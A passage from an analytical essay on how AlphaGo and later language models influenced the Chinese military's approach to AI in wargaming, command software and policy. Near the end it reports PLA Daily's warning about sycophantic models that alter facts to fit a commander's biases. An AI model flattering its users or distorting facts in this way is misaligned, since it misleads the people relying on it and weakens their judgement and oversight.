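They favoured combining written rules with learning. The rules would place the units at the start, when a program gets little feedback about whether a deployment is good. Learning would take over once fighting started and feedback came quickly.

### From contests to military use

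The national contests serve mainly to educate the public. They began in 2017 under the guidance of the National Defense Education Office, and by 2019 they drew several thousand participants from universities, according to Kania. The second contest, in 2018, simulated naval battles between the United States and Japan near Guadalcanal in 1942–43, as well as a modern fleet action. The third simulated a future war across air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. A separate competition in late 2018 let universities, research institutes and companies test their programs against human players and other programs.

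These events can serve the PLA without being PLA projects, because they find talented players, generate data and let developers compare programs. According to Hsieh, Mozi's manufacturer claims that military research units and academies have adopted its software. The claim is plausible, since Kania describes Mozi as a PLA system.

A December 2025 report by the state broadcaster CCTV gives better evidence of military use. According to the report, 2025 was the first year in which the PLA and the People's Armed Police ran a large-scale pilot of wargaming. Twenty units from across the forces and their academies demonstrated dozens of wargame systems at Xuchang, in Henan province. The systems follow the principle of "one war, one game", so each has its own rules of engagement for a particular kind of battle, under common standards. This should make each game more realistic, but a program trained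 on one may not work on another.

A large pilot of wargaming may involve little AI. CCTV reported that leading systems, including Mozi and Miaosuan, had incorporated AI opponents. But in the example it described in most detail, instructors at the Naval Aviation University had a computer calculate the results of a manual wargame they had made, because working them out by hand took too long. The players still made all the decisions. Wu Keyu of the National University of Defense Technology told the broadcaster that AI had become a necessary part of wargames, but that people had to remain involved in planning and decisions.

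Both civilian and military organisations help to write the common standards. The Institute of Automation proposed CICC's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*, issued on 27 November 2025, and a test and training base of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology helped to draft it. CICC is a learned society and the standard is voluntary, so it doesn't bind the PLA. Its stated uses are defence education, emergency drills and business games.

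Much of the document specifies what a program like AlphaGo would need from a wargame. At each step, the software sends a player the situation as that side sees it, the player returns a list of orders, and the software works out the result. This repeats until the battle ends. People and programs can use the same system, which also has connections for language models. For training, programs can play at high speed on one machine with no display or network, and the system saves each game for later study. Developers who follow the standard could enter the same program in many wargames with little extra work, though they would still have to train it for each set of rules.

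## How much AlphaGo changed policy and command systems

Between August 2016 and October 2017, China's military, government and Party leaders each endorsed military AI in a major text. Only the first text mentions AlphaGo.

The CMC's Joint Staff Department, which plans and directs joint operations, published an article in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* on 15 August 2016. In Kania's summary, the department argued that AlphaGo's victory showed AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. It wanted the PLA to build AI, big data and cloud computing into its joint command system. Most of the earlier articles came from scholars and instructors, so this article is the best evidence that the matches impressed the officers who run operations.

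However, the department's article was, according to its subtitle, a study of what Xi said at the CMC's joint operations command centre on 20 April 2016, five weeks after the Seoul match. Li Xuanliang and Li Yun (2016) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for "extraordinary measures" to train joint commanders and for clearer working relationships within the new command structure. The CMC had created that structure by January, before the match. The department therefore had to explain how to make the reorganised system work, and AI was part of its answer, with AlphaGo as a recent and famous example.

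The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan, which doesn't mention AlphaGo, aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The intended military uses included command decision-making, defence equipment and 军事推演, a term that Kania takes to cover planning, analysis and wargaming.

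Neither does Xi's report to the Party Congress that October, which called on the PLA to speed up "military intelligentization". *China Security Report 2022* (Sugiura 杉浦, 2022) says Xi also introduced two concepts for joint operations at the congress, one of them based on networked information systems. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) wrongly says that "intelligentization" did not come up at the 2017 congress.

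Party and government plans rarely name a foreign company's product, so AlphaGo may have been important to the people who drafted these plans even though they didn't mention it. Because of the omissions, the documentary evidence linking AlphaGo to high-level policy comes mainly from one article.

### Was AlphaGo the cause?

Kania wrote in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat "seemingly captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels". She based this on the workshops that followed, the Joint Staff article and the writings of individual officers. These are good evidence that AlphaGo affected how officers talked about AI, but it is harder to show that the PLA would have chosen a different policy without AlphaGo.

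The main difficulty in attributing these changes to AlphaGo is that similar work and ideas predate its March 2016 match in Seoul. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology began work on more intelligent command software in 2006. By December 2015 it had reportedly finished a new system and provided it to some units, at least as an experiment. The team wanted to help commanders plan and decide faster, which is much of what the Joint Staff Department asked for eight months later. Pang Hongliang's article on an "intelligentized" military revolution also came before the match.

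US military initiatives were at least as important as AlphaGo. Kania's executive summary attributes the PLA's early thinking about AI in war to careful analysis of those initiatives and doesn't mention AlphaGo. PLA writers were following the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy before AlphaGo's matches.

AlphaGo could still have changed what the PLA thought command software might do. Kania found no detailed information about how Liu's system worked. If it mostly searched databases and applied written rules, AlphaGo's learned judgement would have been new to its users. Kania also thought that the PLA was giving more attention to wargaming and command decisions, while the US military concentrated on immediate tactical uses. AlphaGo's influence could explain this difference, because the matches were about decisions rather than weapons, but so could the PLA's lack of combat experience, its distrust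 of its commanders' judgement and the decade it had already spent developing command software.

Kania's later wording is milder and easier to defend. In *Command Confrontation* (2025), she writes that AlphaGo "sparked debate within the PLA" about AI and the future of command. She credits the plans and leadership guidance of 2017 with speeding up development and experiments. She may not have changed her mind, though. The paper is a short survey of Chinese command systems for a NATO audience and mentions AlphaGo in only one sentence.

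She had also cautioned in 2017 that the PLA might not hold a single view. She had found no formal PLA strategy for AI, and she thought technical officers and operational commanders probably disagreed. AlphaGo could have mattered a great deal to wargame designers such as Hu Xiaofeng but very little to officers who bought missiles.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made the broader claim in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo's victories were China's "Sputnik moment", comparing their effect to the shock Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Lee gave particular weight to Ke Jie's defeat, which came less than two months before the State Council's plan.

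That is too little time for the match to have prompted the plan. Premier Li Keqiang had already included AI in the government's annual work report that spring, for the first time. In March, two months before Ke played, the government opened a national deep learning laboratory led by the technology company Baidu. The order against live coverage also makes a national shock less likely, because it kept much of the public from watching, although officials could still have been shocked.

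The Seoul match is a more plausible turning point because it came 16 months before the plan. But China was supporting AI before the match. A state research programme had funded intelligent computing and robotics since the 1980s, and the industrial plan *Made in China 2025*, issued in May 2015, covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing. Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, began lobbying for a "China Brain" project the same year. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year AI plan, which it had probably begun drafting before Lee lost. AlphaGo may still have made Chinese leaders more ambitious about AI.

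### From Go programs to language models

The PLA reacted to ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, much as it had to AlphaGo. Chinese officers again looked for military uses for an impressive foreign program. Hu Xiaofeng, who had written about the lessons of AlphaGo for wargaming, published an article in March 2023 on how to regard ChatGPT. According to Kania, he expected it to help with data analysis, decision support and language processing. She adds that ChatGPT showed China was still behind the leading American developers. PLA writers later saw the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a milestone, partly because it promised more efficient models.

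ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise a scout's report or draft an order without the exact rules and complete view that AlphaGo needed, but predicting text doesn't show whether a plan would win the battle. The turn to language models therefore moved attention from machines that take the commander's role towards machines that do a staff officer's work.

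Chinese military researchers soon built their own large language models. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to make such models invent fewer facts. The team, which included researchers from the Academy of Military Science, started with LLaMA-13B, a model from the American company Meta. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue collected online and called the result ChatBIT. It outscored Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot, on four standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. These scores are a poor test of whether ChatBIT had become reliable, because an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the crucial fact wrong.

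*"Aiwu Large Model+"* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed specifically for "intelligentized" command. Its designers work at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the CMC. The system takes in several kinds of data, interprets military language and passes instructions to crewed and uncrewed platforms. Kania also cites PLA researchers who propose dividing command work among several language-model agents.

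Some researchers stayed closer to AlphaGo's example. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes an AI program at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defense University. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing gave it supreme command in large computer wargames. The program imitates a human commander's experience, ways of thinking and even flaws, whereas AlphaGo Zero did better without human examples. The researchers confined the program to a laboratory.

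Students at the same college have used a more modest decision aid. *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reported on an exercise in which the Blue Force launched a surprise attack and the students used the software and its database of tactics to get quickly from reconnaissance reports to a decision. The newspaper does not compare them with students working without the software.

### A staff officer for the battalion

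The most ambitious recent claim is about a language-model agent for battalion headquarters. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) attributes it to a paper by Huang Bo and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, published on 12 March 2026 in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*. According to CW Pakistan, the agent combines fragments from many battlefield reports, ranks the dangers and shows the commander what information is still missing.

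The researchers tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing, as troops and armour pushed inland from the beach. They compared it with five military experts who had studied amphibious warfare and had served for an average of 12 years. The agent reportedly let the command team act 43% faster. It also reportedly recalled important data with over 90% accuracy despite electronic jamming, better than the experts did under the same conditions.

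The speed figure is ambiguous. CW Pakistan writes that the team was 43% faster than before, while The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders. It's also unclear whether the figure refers to a decrease in decision time or an increase in speed. A ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes in the first case and 7 minutes in the second.

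Neither account reports a win rate, the result that made AlphaGo convincing. Faster decisions can be worse, and five experts are a small comparison group. Accuracy of 90% may also be too low for some decisions. If each remembered fact independently had a 90% chance of being right, a commander who needed 20 of them would get all 20 right only 12% of the time.

CW Pakistan's headline says that China has deployed the agent, but the article says only that the team has built it into a command information platform that can support a battalion, and it doesn't name a unit that uses it. The Defense Post describes a test and credits the South China Morning Post for the results.

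That newspaper has misreported a paper from this journal before. In January 2024 it reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* found that the Chinese paper described neither a military AI nor an experiment on Baidu's model. The 2026 story is more specific and may well be right about the test, but its use of the word "deployed" needs better evidence.

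### How much the PLA has adopted

The PLA's interest in AI is much easier to document than its use of AI. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, surveyed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 (36%) discussed "intelligentization" or military AI. Decision-making was the most common topic, with 40 articles, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing people's thinking and 10 on understanding the battlefield. Because the count covers only one year, it can't show whether interest in command rose after AlphaGo.

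Some of these writers were still using Go as evidence seven years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. One argument in Takagi's survey was that AI could predict future wars without learning from human experience of war, because AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had beaten AlphaGo without learning from human games. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which requires exact rules that a future war won't have.

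Takagi also describes a forecast that AI will enter command in three phases. Commanders would first ask language models about similar battles in history. Later the models would turn a commander's guidance into complete operational plans, and eventually AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. The evidence offered for the last phase is AI's high scores in the American bar exam and a biology olympiad. Those scores are useful evidence of knowledge and reasoning, but the exams don't test how AI performs against an enemy trying to deceive it.

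Procurement records are a better guide than newspaper articles to what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the PLA was seeking AI for command, communications, intelligence and targeting. A request shows that a unit wants a product enough to start a purchase, but not that a supplier delivered one that worked. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that open sources aren't enough to measure accurately how far the PLA has adopted AI. It also reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development, but a distant one.

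Chinese specialists have written openly about the obstacles. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts described the problems of developing and fielding military AI. The *PLA Daily* writers in Takagi's survey were especially concerned about data. Reconnaissance and intercepted communications produce plenty of it, but nobody has labelled it for training, and an enemy will mix in false information. One article expressed doubt that any machine short of a quantum computer could learn fast enough to keep up with a battle. AI models have improved enormously since these articles appeared, but better models alone don't give the PLA reliable information about its enemy.

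Takagi therefore thinks Chinese theorists know about AI's weaknesses but are betting that AI will create a new form of war in which many present problems no longer matter. They compare these problems to horse manure in London, which stopped being a crisis when cars replaced carriages. Takagi is wary of this reasoning because earlier theorists also expected too much from one technology. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers argued that bombing alone could break an enemy's will, but no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of bombing. Takagi adds that Germany's new way of using tanks did defeat France in 1940, so the Chinese bet could also succeed.

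Adoption is most visible in training. *The "Virtual Battlefield" Comes Ever Closer to Real Combat* (Zhang 张, Li 李 and Mao 毛, *PLA Daily*, October 2026) describes a Rocket Force brigade that had added AI to its simulator. Soldiers had often felt that the old version was like a video game, without the pressure of combat. The new one copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a digital battlefield, where an AI-controlled Blue Force attacks them. In one drill, jamming failed to stop a drone, which came within a kilometre while the crew took aim. The software also records which team reacted late and where coordination failed, which instructors had previously judged partly from impressions.

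*PLA Daily* had urged the military to use AI in this way in June 2017, after Ke Jie's defeat. The brigade's system matches that proposal fairly well, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the Blue Force chooses its actions, so it may follow written rules rather than use a method like AlphaGo's.

### Keeping commanders in charge

Officially, the military still holds that AI cannot replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that *PLA Daily* can keep making this promise. Even an AI that only advises could weaken a commander's judgement, particularly if it tends to agree with him. In June, Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that *PLA Daily* had called for action against models that alter facts to fit their users' biases.

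AlphaGo's good moves could look like mistakes. A flattering language model poses almost the reverse problem, because it would endorse the commander's own mistake. Kania describes an older form of this worry from 2022, when two *PLA Daily* writers warned that algorithms could trap commanders in an information "cocoon" by showing them more and more of the same material.

The leaders of China and the United States have also discussed human control of AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans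 must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported.

No written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. The agreement's wording would matter a great deal for command systems, because "involved" could describe an officer in the loop, who must approve each action, or one on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene.
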